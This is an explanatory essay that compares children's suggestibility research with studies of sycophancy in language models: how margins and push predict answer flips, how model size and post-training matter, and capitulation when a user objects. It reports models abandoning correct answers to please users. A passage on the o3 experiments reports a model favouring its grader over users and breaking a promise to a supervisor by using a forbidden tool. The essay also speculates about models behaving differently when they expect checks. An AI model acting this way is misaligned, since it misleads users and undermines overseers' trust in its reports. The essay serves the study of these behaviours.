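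Connolly's review of earlier work on the theory similarly concludes that strengthening children's memories makes them more resistant to suggestion, but that it has not removed the differences between age groups.

### Separating memory from compliance

In 1987 Stephen Ceci, David Ross and Michael Toglia published four experiments on how much of young children's suggestibility comes from memory and how much from deference to adults. In the first, children aged 3 to 12 heard illustrated stories. A day later an adult gave half of them false information about some details, and two days after that all the children tried to pick out the pictures they had seen. Children who had heard nothing false did equally well at every age. An age difference appeared only among the misled children, where preschoolers were the most likely to choose pictures that matched the false information.

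In the second experiment, a 7-year-old child supplied the false information instead of an adult. Preschoolers were then less suggestible, although they heard the same information. Part of the effect in the first experiment therefore came from the speaker's standing rather than from weak memories.

For the third and fourth experiments, Ceci and his colleagues used the Modified Test, which McCloskey and Zaragoza had designed to keep social pressure and gap-filling from affecting the result. In the usual test, a person who saw a hammer and heard about a wrench chooses between the two. In the Modified Test, the person chooses between the hammer and something new, such as a screwdriver.

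To see why this is an improvement, suppose that 40 out of 100 children remember the hammer, whether or not anyone has misled them.

- **Usual test.** In the control group, the other 60 guess and half of them are right, which makes 70 correct answers. In the misled group, the 60 who have forgotten the hammer may all choose the wrench because they have just heard of it, which leaves 40 correct answers. The suggestion appears to have done great damage, although it has changed no memory of the hammer.
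- **Modified Test.** The wrench is not an option, so the misled children who have forgotten the hammer have to guess too. Both groups get 70 right. If the misled group scores lower, the suggestion must have harmed the memory itself.

Ceci and his colleagues found such a deficit. In Connolly's account, preschoolers and adults heard a story about a boy's first flight, and the next day half of them received false information about two details. Two days later, the misled preschoolers did worse on the Modified Test than the other preschoolers, but the misled adults did no worse than the other adults. Rosendaul and colleagues treat these experiments as early evidence that suggestions can distort young children's memories and not just their reports.

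Other laboratories have had mixed results. Zaragoza and her colleagues ran four experiments of this kind with children as young as 3 and found no damage to memory, even when they gave the false information twice or made the children wait longer before the test. Marche had half of a group of preschoolers hear some material once and taught it to the other half until they knew it. Misled children often reported the false details, but these rarely affected their memory of the original material.

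Failures to find an effect are weak evidence here, because the Modified Test is not very sensitive. Suppose that in the example above the suggestion erases the memory of the hammer in 20 of the 40 children who had it. Half of those 20 will still guess correctly, so the score falls by only 10 points, from 70 to 60. A child whose memory has only faded may also still remember enough to reject a screwdriver that nobody has mentioned.

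Just before the test, Stephen Lindsay and his colleagues told 4-year-olds, 8-year-olds and adults that the later account of the story contained mistakes and that they should not repeat anything from it. This warning reduced errors at every age, so even the youngest understood it. Misled participants still failed to report some of the original details, to about the same extent in all three age groups. Suggestions therefore probably do some harm to memory, but there is little evidence that they do more harm in young children, and most of it comes from Ceci and his collaborators.

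### Margin and push

In these experiments, psychologists can only infer how strong a memory is. A language model's preference between two answers is easier to measure because the model assigns a probability to each. Researchers usually express this preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, measured in logits. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 88% and Sydney 12%, the ratio is about 7.3 and the log-odds are about 2. Equal probabilities give 0, and a negative number means Sydney has the higher probability.

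Two quantities follow from this. The margin is how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to a given wrong one before any pressure:

margin = ln P(correct) − ln P(wrong), with no suggestion in the prompt

The push is how far a suggestion moves that preference towards the wrong answer:

push = margin − [ln P(correct) − ln P(wrong), with the suggestion in the prompt]

The model changes its answer only when the push is greater than the margin. The invented cases below assume the model has only two possible answers.

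| Margin | Push | Preference left | Probability of the correct answer, before and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% → 62% | Stands |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 88% → 38% | Flips |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 98% → 73% | Stands |

The suggestion moves the third model the furthest, but that model keeps its answer because it started with a larger margin. A flip rate therefore can't show whether a model resists suggestions or started with a stronger preference. All the flip rates for factual questions in the previous section combine the two effects.

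De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, use this fact to break down the difference between any two models that face the same question and the same suggestion:

difference in preference left = difference in margin − difference in push

In the last two rows of the table, for instance, the preference left differs by 1.5 logits. The third model's margin is 2 logits larger, but its push is also 0.5 logits larger, which offsets part of that advantage.

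### What size and post-training each change

De Marez and colleagues applied this breakdown to 56 openly available models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, counting base and post-trained versions separately. For each factual question, the models chose between the correct answer and one of five plausible wrong ones. The researchers averaged over the order of the options in case a model favoured one position.

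Two filters kept lucky guesses out of the results. A model had to prefer the correct answer when the prompt contained no suggestion, and it had to produce that answer unaided in at least one of 20 attempts. The median question that passed had 19 correct attempts out of 20, and only 6.6% had just one.

Each remaining question then appeared with 13 different additions to the prompt. Eight endorsed the wrong answer, for example as the user's own belief or an expert's opinion, and flipped between 17% and 55% of answers. The other five gave social context without endorsing an answer, such as a user's claim to be a professor, and flipped fewer than 1%.

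De Marez and colleagues measured the effect of size by comparing the smallest and largest models in each family on questions both got right. This avoids the bias in Christophe and colleagues' medical comparison, where the larger models' flip rates included harder questions. De Marez and colleagues call fully post-trained models "instruction-tuned". The median changes were as follows.

| From smallest to largest model | Base | Post-trained |
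|---|---|---|
| Change in margin (logits) | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Change in push (logits) | +0.85 | −1.44 |
| Change in preference left after the suggestion (logits) | +2.19 | +9.55 |
| Comparisons in which the larger model kept the stronger preference | 81.0% | 94.1% |

Among both base and post-trained models, larger models held correct answers more firmly, but the gain was 2.7 times as large among post-trained models. Suggestions moved large base models slightly more than small ones, but moved large post-trained models less than small ones.

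This difference shows in the flip rates. Among post-trained models, the flip rate fell clearly with size for both loosely and firmly held answers, but among base models it showed no clear trend. In larger base models, larger margins kept some answers from flipping, but the larger push flipped others that had been safe in smaller models. Flip rates alone therefore don't show that most of a base model's preferences for the correct answer strengthen with size.

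Size was the better predictor of how easily a model flipped, but post-training increased the margin more. In 23 pairs of base and post-trained models of the same size, post-training raised the median margin by 10.75 logits, and the flip rate on identical questions fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. The push also grew by 2.67 logits, so post-training also seems to make models easier to influence.

Most of that increase in push comes from a change of scale. Post-trained models generally have more extreme preferences, and their margins were spread over a range 3.9 times as wide as those of base models. If post-training simply multiplied every preference by 3.9, the margin and the push would grow by the same factor and no answer would change. De Marez and colleagues therefore divided each model's figures by the standard deviation of its own margins. After this correction, the gain in margin was still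 large, at 1.10 standard deviations, but the difference in push shrank to 0.15 standard deviations in the post-trained models' favour, which could easily be due to chance. Post-training strengthened the models' preference for the correct answer but did not make them harder to move in proportion to the strength of that preference.

The size figures in the table are in raw logits, so part of the 7.68 may come from a wider logit scale in the larger models. The flip rate doesn't depend on that scale, so a wider scale can't explain why the rate falls in post-trained models.

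Average margins can also be a poor guide to flip rates, since only answers near the threshold can flip. When the prompt offered a bribe for the wrong answer, the typical answer's margin was about 7 logits larger after post-training than in the base model. But the flip rate fell by less than one percentage point, because 327 answers stopped flipping and 301 others started to.

### When post-training makes small models worse

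Small models didn't reliably benefit from post-training. De Marez and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of 23 models by worst-case flip rate, the flip rate under whichever suggestion worked best against each model. The post-trained version had a lower rate in 17 pairs and a higher rate in six. Five of those six had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among models below 7 billion parameters, post-training typically raised the rate by 42 percentage points where it made the model worse and lowered it by 9 where it helped.

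The breakdown into margin and push explains most of this reversal. Post-training increased small models' margin only modestly, and it made those with up to 2 billion parameters more responsive to suggestions, even after the correction for scale. When De Marez and colleagues simulated flip rates with the same average margin and push for base and post-trained models, about 80% of the link between size and the effect of post-training disappeared. Post-training may lead a model to give more weight to what users say, which would do the most harm when the model has few firm answers.

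This result complicates the comparison with childhood. If post-training were a kind of upbringing, its effect would depend on how much the model already knew, and a forecast based on size alone would not account for that. The study's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and all its questions are multiple-choice with two options, so it is weak evidence about the largest current assistants or free-text answers.

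### Firmness above 7 billion parameters

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured margin and push similarly but focused on the stages of training. Their main experiments cover 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models through successive stages of post-training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with up to four options, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. The researchers recorded the probability of each option letter just before the model answered.

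They then sorted the questions a model had answered correctly into five equal groups, from the smallest margin to the largest. The margin grew several-fold from the first group to the last, but the push varied by a factor of two or three at most, so the flip rate fell steeply, down to a few percent in the group with the largest margins. Yao and colleagues conclude that a model's overall flip rate mostly reflects the size of its margins. This applies when the suggestion is in the same prompt as the question. Once a model has answered and the user objects, a large margin does much less to prevent a flip in most post-trained models.

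Post-training made all these models firmer in their answers. It multiplied the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by between 2 and 20, depending on the model and the questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, changed by only a few percentage points, so a model can become much firmer while learning very little.

Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", also made the models more likely to choose it. On MMLU, this had at least half the effect of a professor's claim that the answer was B. Some of what looks like deference to a person is therefore probably just the effect of having the letter in the prompt.

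Yao and colleagues also checked larger models, using Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 7 to 72 billion. Here their results differ from those of De Marez and colleagues in two respects:

- **Margin.** Size added little firmness to base models, whose typical lead stayed between 2 and 5 logits from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 70-billion Llama base model was less firm than the post-trained model with 8 billion, at 3.5 logits against 5.0 in a plain prompt.
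- **Push.** The push did not shrink with size, even in post-trained models. A plain statement of the user's opinion moved Llama by 2 to 4 logits at both sizes, and among the post-trained Qwen models the largest pushes were at 32 and 72 billion.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different model sizes tested. De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models in families that go down to 0.3 billion parameters, while Yao and colleagues started at 7 billion. If base models gain most of their firmness at small sizes, both results can be right. The same reasoning applies to the push. Post-trained models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were especially responsive to suggestions, so replacing one with a large model would lower the push considerably. This explanation also fits the factual results in the previous section, where flip rates fell most at small sizes.

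The measurements also differ in which questions they cover and which answers they compare. De Marez and colleagues used only questions both models could answer correctly, and compared the correct answer with one plausible wrong answer at a time. Yao and colleagues' main measure of firmness covers all questions and compares the model's first choice, right or wrong, with its closest rival. Suppose a larger model is more confident on the questions a small one could already answer, but also answers many harder questions with little confidence. The first method would show a clear gain in firmness, and the second might show almost none. To settle the matter, someone would have to test the same questions at every model size from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

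In both studies, post-training made models hold their answers much more firmly, and neither study gives any reason to expect much more firmness from enlarging a base model beyond about 7 billion parameters. A forecast of how firmly the next model will hold its answers should therefore start with how its developer plans to post-train it.

### How far a margin resembles a memory

The best support for the parallel is that firmly held answers were harder to change in both children and models. Children were harder to mislead about slides they had seen twice, and models flipped less often on questions where their margin was larger. The evidence about children is stronger in one way, because Pezdek and Roe varied the strength of the memory themselves. Yao and colleagues only sorted questions by margin, and the questions in the firmest group may have differed in other ways.

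The work on models suggests how weaker memories could have made preschoolers more suggestible in the first experiment by Ceci, Ross and Toglia, even though children of all ages recognised the pictures equally well when nobody had misled them. The recognition test recorded only whether a child picked the right picture. Two models with margins of 1 and 10 would also get the same score on a test without suggestions, but a push of 2 would flip only the first. The 3-year-olds may have had weaker memories that were still strong enough for the test. Researchers can't check this the way they can check a model's probabilities, so it remains a possibility.

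The comparison is weaker for what the memory contains. Children in suggestibility experiments answer questions about a single event, often one that lasted only a few minutes, whereas a model's margin on the capital of Australia reflects general knowledge from a very large number of texts. The nearest counterpart in a child is something like the child's own name, or the details that stayed the same in all four of Connolly's play sessions, and even young children are hard to mislead about these. The age trend in suggestibility comes mostly from fragile memories of single events, so it isn't a direct guide to how general knowledge holds up as a model grows.

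Overwriting has no counterpart in these tests, because a suggestion in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. In a new conversation without the suggestion, the original preference returns in full. The second version of trace-strength theory, in which a suggestion competes with a memory that is still there, therefore describes models much better. The most worrying outcome for a child witness, a memory that no later questioning can restore, doesn't arise when a model gives way within a conversation.

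Finally, Yao and colleagues stress that the firmness that protects a model's correct answers from bad suggestions also protects its mistakes from correction. If a larger model were firmer about everything, it would be harder both to mislead and to correct. Encouragingly, Seo and colleagues found that in most families, larger models were more likely to accept a correct suggestion after a wrong answer. That would make sense if larger models hold their mistakes less firmly than their correct answers, which depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

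## Social motivation: approval, authority and objections

Preschoolers tested by Ceci, Ross and Toglia accepted fewer false details from a 7-year-old than from an adult. Memory strength can't explain this difference, which psychologists attribute partly to social motives. It also can't explain why most post-trained models give up even firmly held answers once the user objects and names another one. Children get better at withstanding an adult's pressure as they grow up, but models don't steadily get better at withstanding objections as they get larger. How readily a model gives in depends mostly on how its developers trained it.

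### Cross-examination

A child who testifies in a criminal trial is usually cross-examined by the opposing lawyer. The lawyer wants the child to agree with the other side's account or to look unreliable, so most of the questions are leading. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews how this affects children's answers. In one set of trial transcripts, 75% of complainants aged 5 to 13 changed at least one part of their testimony under cross-examination, and some withdrew their allegations altogether. Transcripts can't show whether these changes made the testimony more accurate, because there is no independent record of what happened.

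Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne staged a surprise trip to a police station for 5- and 6-year-olds. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child for a free account of the trip and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of their interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, if a child had reported trying on handcuffs, the interviewer asked whether they were heavy, then expressed doubt that it had happened and suggested that someone had told the child to say it. Most of the reasons interviewers gave for disbelieving the children came from court transcripts.

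Under this questioning, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They changed correct answers as readily as wrong ones. Their accuracy ended up no better than guessing, even among children who had answered everything correctly the first time. When Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with 9- and 10-year-olds, the older children changed fewer answers and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

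Forgetting explains little of this. In a follow-up study, children did equally badly whether the cross-examination came one to three days or eight months after the first interview. A week after the cross-examination, an adult who had been on the trip but had not interviewed the children before asked them the original questions again. Their accuracy returned to its earlier level, and they abandoned most of the changes they had made. If the cross-examination had altered their memories, many of the errors should have remained. The children had apparently complied with the interviewer while still knowing what had happened.

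Confusion may also have contributed, because cross-examiners ask convoluted questions and children often don't notice when they have misunderstood one. A confused child would also recover once asked a simple question. But the differences between children favour a social explanation. Among 5- and 6-year-olds, those whom teachers rated low in self-esteem, self-confidence and assertiveness did particularly badly, while IQ, memory and language ability made little difference within the normal range.

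Turtle and Wells showed a film of a staged child abduction to 8-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults, and the next day asked each ten ordinary questions and ten in the style of a cross-examination. Every age group, including adults, was less accurate on the cross-examination questions. Overall accuracy was 41% at age 8, 65% at age 12 and 61% among adults, although the age difference was only marginally significant.

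In Turtle and Wells's study, 12-year-olds did as well as adults, but on the Gudjonsson scale the tendency to change answers after criticism kept falling through the teens. The Gudjonsson results are better evidence about adolescents because Turtle and Wells gave no details of their questions, and their accuracy figures combine memory of the film with resistance to the questioner.

### Conformity with a group

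People also give way to groups that ask them no questions. In Solomon Asch's experiments, an adult had to say which of three lines matched another line after seven people working for Asch had agreed on an obviously wrong answer. The adults followed the group about a third of the time, according to *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* (Sun and Yu, 2016).

Younger children conform more than older ones. When Walker and Andrade ran the task with groups of classmates, 85% of children aged 3 to 5 went along with a wrong majority, compared with 42% of those aged 6 to 8. Sun and Yu suspect that some of the youngest didn't understand the task and copied the others just to have an answer.

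Much of this conformity happens only in public. Haun and Tomasello found that 4-year-olds followed a wrong majority 31.5% of the time when they answered aloud in front of the others, but only 9.3% of the time when they pointed in private. Corriveau and Harris had adults name the wrong line as the longest, and some children agreed. But when the children then had to choose the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they went by what they saw. Even those who had agreed with the adults had known the right answer.

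Costanzo and Shaw tested four groups between the ages of 7 and 21 and found that conformity with peers rose with age and then fell. A child who has largely stopped deferring to adults may be starting to defer to peers.

Sun and Yu tested whether peers change children's private opinions. They asked children to rate the attractiveness of 90 faces, showed them ratings supposedly given by a group of peers, and asked them to rate the faces again half an hour later, with no peers in the room. Six-year-olds moved towards the group's ratings, but 5-year-olds did not. Another group of 6-year-olds still showed the effect a day later. Sun and Yu suggest that private conformity develops later than public compliance. The age at which it begins is uncertain, because the two groups compared had about 20 children each and the difference between them was not quite statistically significant. But if they are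 right, some social influence turns from compliance into belief as children mature, rather than simply weakening.

### What happens when a user objects

In the language model test closest to a cross-examination, the model answers a question and the user then objects. Yao and colleagues ran this test on the same 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that they used to measure margin and push. In one version, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers neither a reason nor another answer.

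Only three of the four base models could be compared, because the fourth stopped giving usable answers in the second turn. Those three dropped no more than 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of the firmest fifth. Every post-trained model dropped more than its base model did. The finished assistants dropped over half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

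When the user replied "I think the answer is B" instead, with B a wrong option, the post-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. The same sentence placed before the question had changed only 12% to 52% of answers. In most of these models, a large margin no longer offered much protection:

- OLMo-2 gave up every one of its firmest answers, and Llama-3.1 and Mistral nearly all of theirs.
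- Tülu-3, which other developers built from the Llama-3.1 base model, gave up between a third and three quarters, depending on the stage of training.
- Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, though nearly all of its loosest ones. It resisted better on firm answers than its own base model did.

Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training creates capitulation. They call it compliance because a model that was weighing evidence would change a firm answer less often than a weakly held one. The evidence that post-training is the cause is strong for bare objections, but the question isn't settled. In a study they cite by Genadi and colleagues, base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters dropped their answers about half the time after a similar challenge. The test for compliance is harder to accept as a general one, because the Llama-3.1 base model, which had received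 no post-training, switched to the named answer about half the time however firm its own answer was.

Psychologists have better ways to tell compliance from changed belief, but not all of them work on language models. Asking again a week later worked with the children in Zajac's study. A model returns to its original answer in any new conversation, so asking again can't show whether its belief had changed when it gave way. A practical task like the rabbit's bridge is more promising. After a model has agreed that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a researcher could ask it to plan a visit to the national parliament without mentioning the dispute. If it planned a trip to Canberra, that would suggest it had only gone along with the user.

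### Objections to models of different sizes

If capitulation followed the human pattern, larger models should give in to objections less often. Camila Blank and colleagues tested this in models from three families for *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, so the larger models didn't face harder questions than the smaller ones. The user then objected in one of 17 ways. Eleven of the objections gave no alternative answer ("That's wrong! Try again."), and six named a wrong one. The models gave up their correct answers at these rates.

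| Model | No alternative | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46% | 98% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 27% | 53% |

When the user named a wrong answer, the largest model in each family resisted it better than the smallest, although Qwen3 hardly improved. When the user only objected, larger Qwen3 and Llama models gave in more often than small ones, while the larger OLMo-2 model gave in less often. Size alone therefore did not predict even the direction of the change when the user only objected.

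The smallest Qwen3 model almost never reacted to a bare objection (first column), but it probably isn't resistant to pressure, because it switched to a wrong answer in 59% of cases when the user supplied one. This would make sense if it tended to repeat whichever letter was most prominent in the conversation. Several of the objections were also orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", so part of the rise with size may be due to better instruction-following. Similarly, the 5-year-olds in Sun and Yu's study may have ignored the group's ratings because they didn't understand them.

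### Whose suggestions models follow

Both children and models respond to who is speaking. De Marez and colleagues compared the eight kinds of endorsement in their single-prompt test of 56 models. These are the average shares of correct answers that flipped for each kind.

| Who or what supports the wrong answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert | 55% |
| The user, very sure | 47% |
| A random person's testimonial | 46% |
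| The user, at the next lower level of certainty | 34% |
| A bribe for giving that answer | 33% |
| The user, at the level below that | 24% |
| A majority | 21% |
| The user, very unsure | 17% |

The order was much the same in most of the models. Oddly, a majority moved the models less than one random person did, whereas Asch's adults, and even more so Walker and Andrade's preschoolers, found a unanimous group hard to resist. The comparison is loose, because those people had the group in front of them and the models only read a sentence about one. Still, it is some evidence that the models were not reacting to social pressure as people do. A model that disagrees with a majority it reads about doesn't risk looking foolish, as a child alone against three classmates does.

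Yao and colleagues asked whether post-training creates this sensitivity to speakers. They chose ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and tested each in base and post-trained models on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion had the larger effect in both versions. Base models already gave a professor's claim more weight than the unreliable stranger's. In most families, post-training widened the differences without changing the order much.

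This ranking can be explained without a social motive. In ordinary writing, a professor's answer to a question in their own field is usually right. A base model that has learned this pattern will give the professor's answer a higher probability, even if it has no motive to please anyone. The same goes for the user's own opinion, which the base models also favoured over a bare mention of the option.

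The effects changed with model size in a way that resembles growing up. In the Llama-3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters, the user's opinion had a larger effect than the professor's, by 0.75 logits. At 70 billion parameters, the difference was only 0.13 logits. Among the post-trained Qwen2.5 models, the user's opinion had a slightly larger effect in the smallest model, but the professor's had a larger effect in the largest, by 1.8 logits. Larger post-trained models also discounted unreliable sources more. For a stranger who is nearly always wrong, the discount was 0.2 logits in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 4 logits in the larger ones.

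Children also learn to judge advisers. Sun and Yu mention a study in which children aged 3 to 6 already took an adviser's expertise into account. Zajac and colleagues suggest that older children may resist cross-examination better partly because they have learned that adults can be deceptive in conversation. So children seem to get better at resisting other people's pressure as they get better at understanding them. Larger models are better at judging who is likely to be right, but many are no better at keeping a correct answer when the user simply objects.

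### How preference training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like assistants to agree with them, and developers train assistants on what people like. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described pairs of answers by 23 features and tested which features predicted the answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best.

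Newer evidence suggests that this preference is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers from three collections of human preferences by how much they agreed with the user. In all three, the preferred and rejected answers most often tied. The preferred answer was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, but by only 10.6 percentage points in a set from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had made a correct factual claim.

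The collections differed most when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where a good assistant ought to disagree. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Developers who trained one model on each collection would therefore reward different behaviour, even if the models were the same size.

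A weak preference can still have a large effect once training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. In standard preference training, developers first build a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to score answers. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is larger when training pushes harder towards high scores.

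Suppose, to keep it simple, that all answers agreeing with a user's false claim get one score and all answers correcting it get another. Then

log-odds of agreeing after training = log-odds before + β × (score for agreeing − score for correcting)

If the last term is 1, a model that agreed with the claim 20% of the time before training will agree 40% of the time afterwards, while a model that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time. The same bias in the reward therefore increases agreement much more where the model was unsure to begin with, so knowledge can protect a model during training as well as in conversation. If correcting the claim scores higher than agreeing with it, the term is negative and training makes the model less sycophantic.

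Shapira and colleagues then checked which sign is more common in practice. For each question in a set where the user was mistaken, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Corrections got the higher average score on most questions, but agreement did on roughly 30% to 40%. Where agreement scored higher, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of answers to pick from. On the other questions, it made the model less sycophantic.

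People may prefer a wrong answer because they believe it, not because it flatters them. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater who shares the user's misconception will rate an answer that agrees with it as better. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Raters who only wanted correct answers could then teach a model to agree with people.

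### Capitulation from neutral data

Blank and colleagues found that preference training can increase capitulation even when the data don't favour agreement. They studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Under bare objections, the model gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and 32% after the preference training that followed.

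The preference data contained almost nothing that resembled this behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give way in any of them. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

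The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, on the theory that a model can learn from the difference in quality. The larger model also gives way to a bare objection much more often, as the table above shows. Training moves the student towards the traits that distinguish the large model from the small one, apparently including traits that can't be seen in any single answer. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models and found that the ratio of the two teachers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

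When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the student's capitulation rate fell to 0.6%. This result needs some caution because the student also did much worse on the exam questions, with 39% accuracy compared with 58% for the student trained on the original labels. Tülu-3-8B provides a cleaner comparison. Its official preference training left it with a capitulation rate of 7%. When they trained the same earlier version on the same prompts, but with answers from the two Qwen3 models, the rate was 27%. Exam accuracy barely differed and model size was the same, so changing the source of the training answers nearly quadrupled the rate by itself.

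This means model size can also affect deference indirectly. A developer may choose a large model as a teacher because it writes better answers, and the student may also learn its tendency to defer. A small student would then be more deferential because its teacher was large.

### Whom a trained model is pleasing

A child who wants approval usually wants it from the adult asking the questions, whereas a model's reward doesn't come from its user. During preference training, it comes from a rater or a program that imitates one, and the rater's wishes are at least close to a user's. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade automatically, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, and this program may reward something quite different from what the user wants.

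Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whose preferences a model follows when its grader and its users disagree. They used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents about what different parties prefer. For example, one set of documents said the grader liked one style of code and users liked another, and a second set reversed these preferences. If the code followed the grader's supposed preference both times, the model was responding to what it had learned about the grader.

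Over the course of training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The balance among the other parties changed comparatively little. Training had made the model more responsive to the grader, which hands out the reward, but not more obedient to users or to authority in general.

The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

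A model of this kind would agree with a mistaken user if it had learned that graders reward agreement, but correct the user if it had learned that they reward accuracy. A stronger motive to please graders could therefore increase or reduce sycophancy. These experiments covered coding tasks, though, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may think about graders in those tasks but still rely on habits of satisfying the user in ordinary chat.

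### Whether models have a motive to agree

Calling something a motive is useful only if it predicts when the behaviour will change. The social explanation predicts that children will conform less in private, accept less from another child than from an adult, and return to the truth when a neutral person asks. Psychologists have observed all three. The experiments on o3 meet a similar standard. When the researchers changed what the model had learned about its reward, its behaviour changed to match, so "motive" is a reasonable word for what they measured.

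No one has yet shown that capitulation depends on what a model expects to gain from it. Most post-trained models gave up firm and loose answers alike when the user named an alternative, and capitulation spread through data that did not reward agreement. Both findings are at least as consistent with an incidental habit from training as with a wish to please, so for now "motivation" mostly names the behavior without explaining it.

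The trends in children and models don't match. Children became better at resisting the same cross-examination between the ages of 5 and 10. Among models with similar numbers of parameters, Qwen2.5 Instruct kept most of its firm answers and OLMo-2 kept none, while different preference data raised Tülu-3's share from 7% to 27%. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a tenfold increase in Llama-2's size hardly changed how often it kept a correct answer after an objection.

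This conclusion applies to objections in conversation, not to every form of deference. For suggestions in the prompt, De Marez and colleagues found that size and its interaction with post-training accounted for about 63% of the explained variation between models, and the part of post-training's effect that was the same at every size for about 15%. Their analysis mostly compared base models with finished assistants, so it couldn't detect many of the differences between developers' training. But the result is a good reason not to extend the conclusion about objections to suggestions in the prompt.

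The method Højmark and colleagues used on code could settle whether models have a motive for capitulating. Researchers could train one copy of a chat model on documents in which graders reward agreement with users, and another on documents in which graders reward keeping a correct answer, and then object to both copies' answers. If the two copies gave in equally often, habit would be the better explanation, and developers would do best to look for the cause in their training data. If the first copy gave in much more often, the model would be agreeing because it expected a reward, and it might stop agreeing only where it expected somebody to check.

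## Accepting the premise of a question

A question can mislead even when nobody presses for an answer or objects to one. Binet found this when he asked children about the thread attaching a button that was actually glued on. Children get better at rejecting false premises with age, but adults still overlook those that are close to the truth. Larger language models are at best modestly better than smaller ones at rejecting false premises, while models of similar size from different developers can differ greatly.

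### Children and nonsense questions

If an adult asks young children whether a jumper is angrier than a tree, many of them will answer. *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001) recounts a 1980 study by Hughes and Grieve, which suggested that children try to answer nonsensical questions instead of asking what they mean or showing doubt. Waterman writes in *From the archive* (2024) that the children generally agreed that jumpers are angrier.

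*Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2000) asked 5- to 8-year-olds a mixture of sensible and nonsensical questions. Half were closed questions, which call for a yes or a no, and half were open ones, such as "What do feet have for breakfast?" The children tried to answer three-quarters of the closed nonsense questions but only a small proportion of the open ones. All the closed nonsense questions compared two things, so another experiment included closed questions without a comparison, and children tried to answer those too.

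Three weeks after the first experiment, the same children were asked which questions were sensible and which were silly. *Children's Uncertain Responses when Testifying about Alleged Sexual Abuse in Scottish Courts* (Andrews, Ahern and Lamb, 2017) reports that 92% to 96% of the children who had answered nonsense questions could tell the difference. Most of these children therefore knew enough to reject the questions, but they may not have used that knowledge at the time because nobody had yet asked them to look for silly ones.

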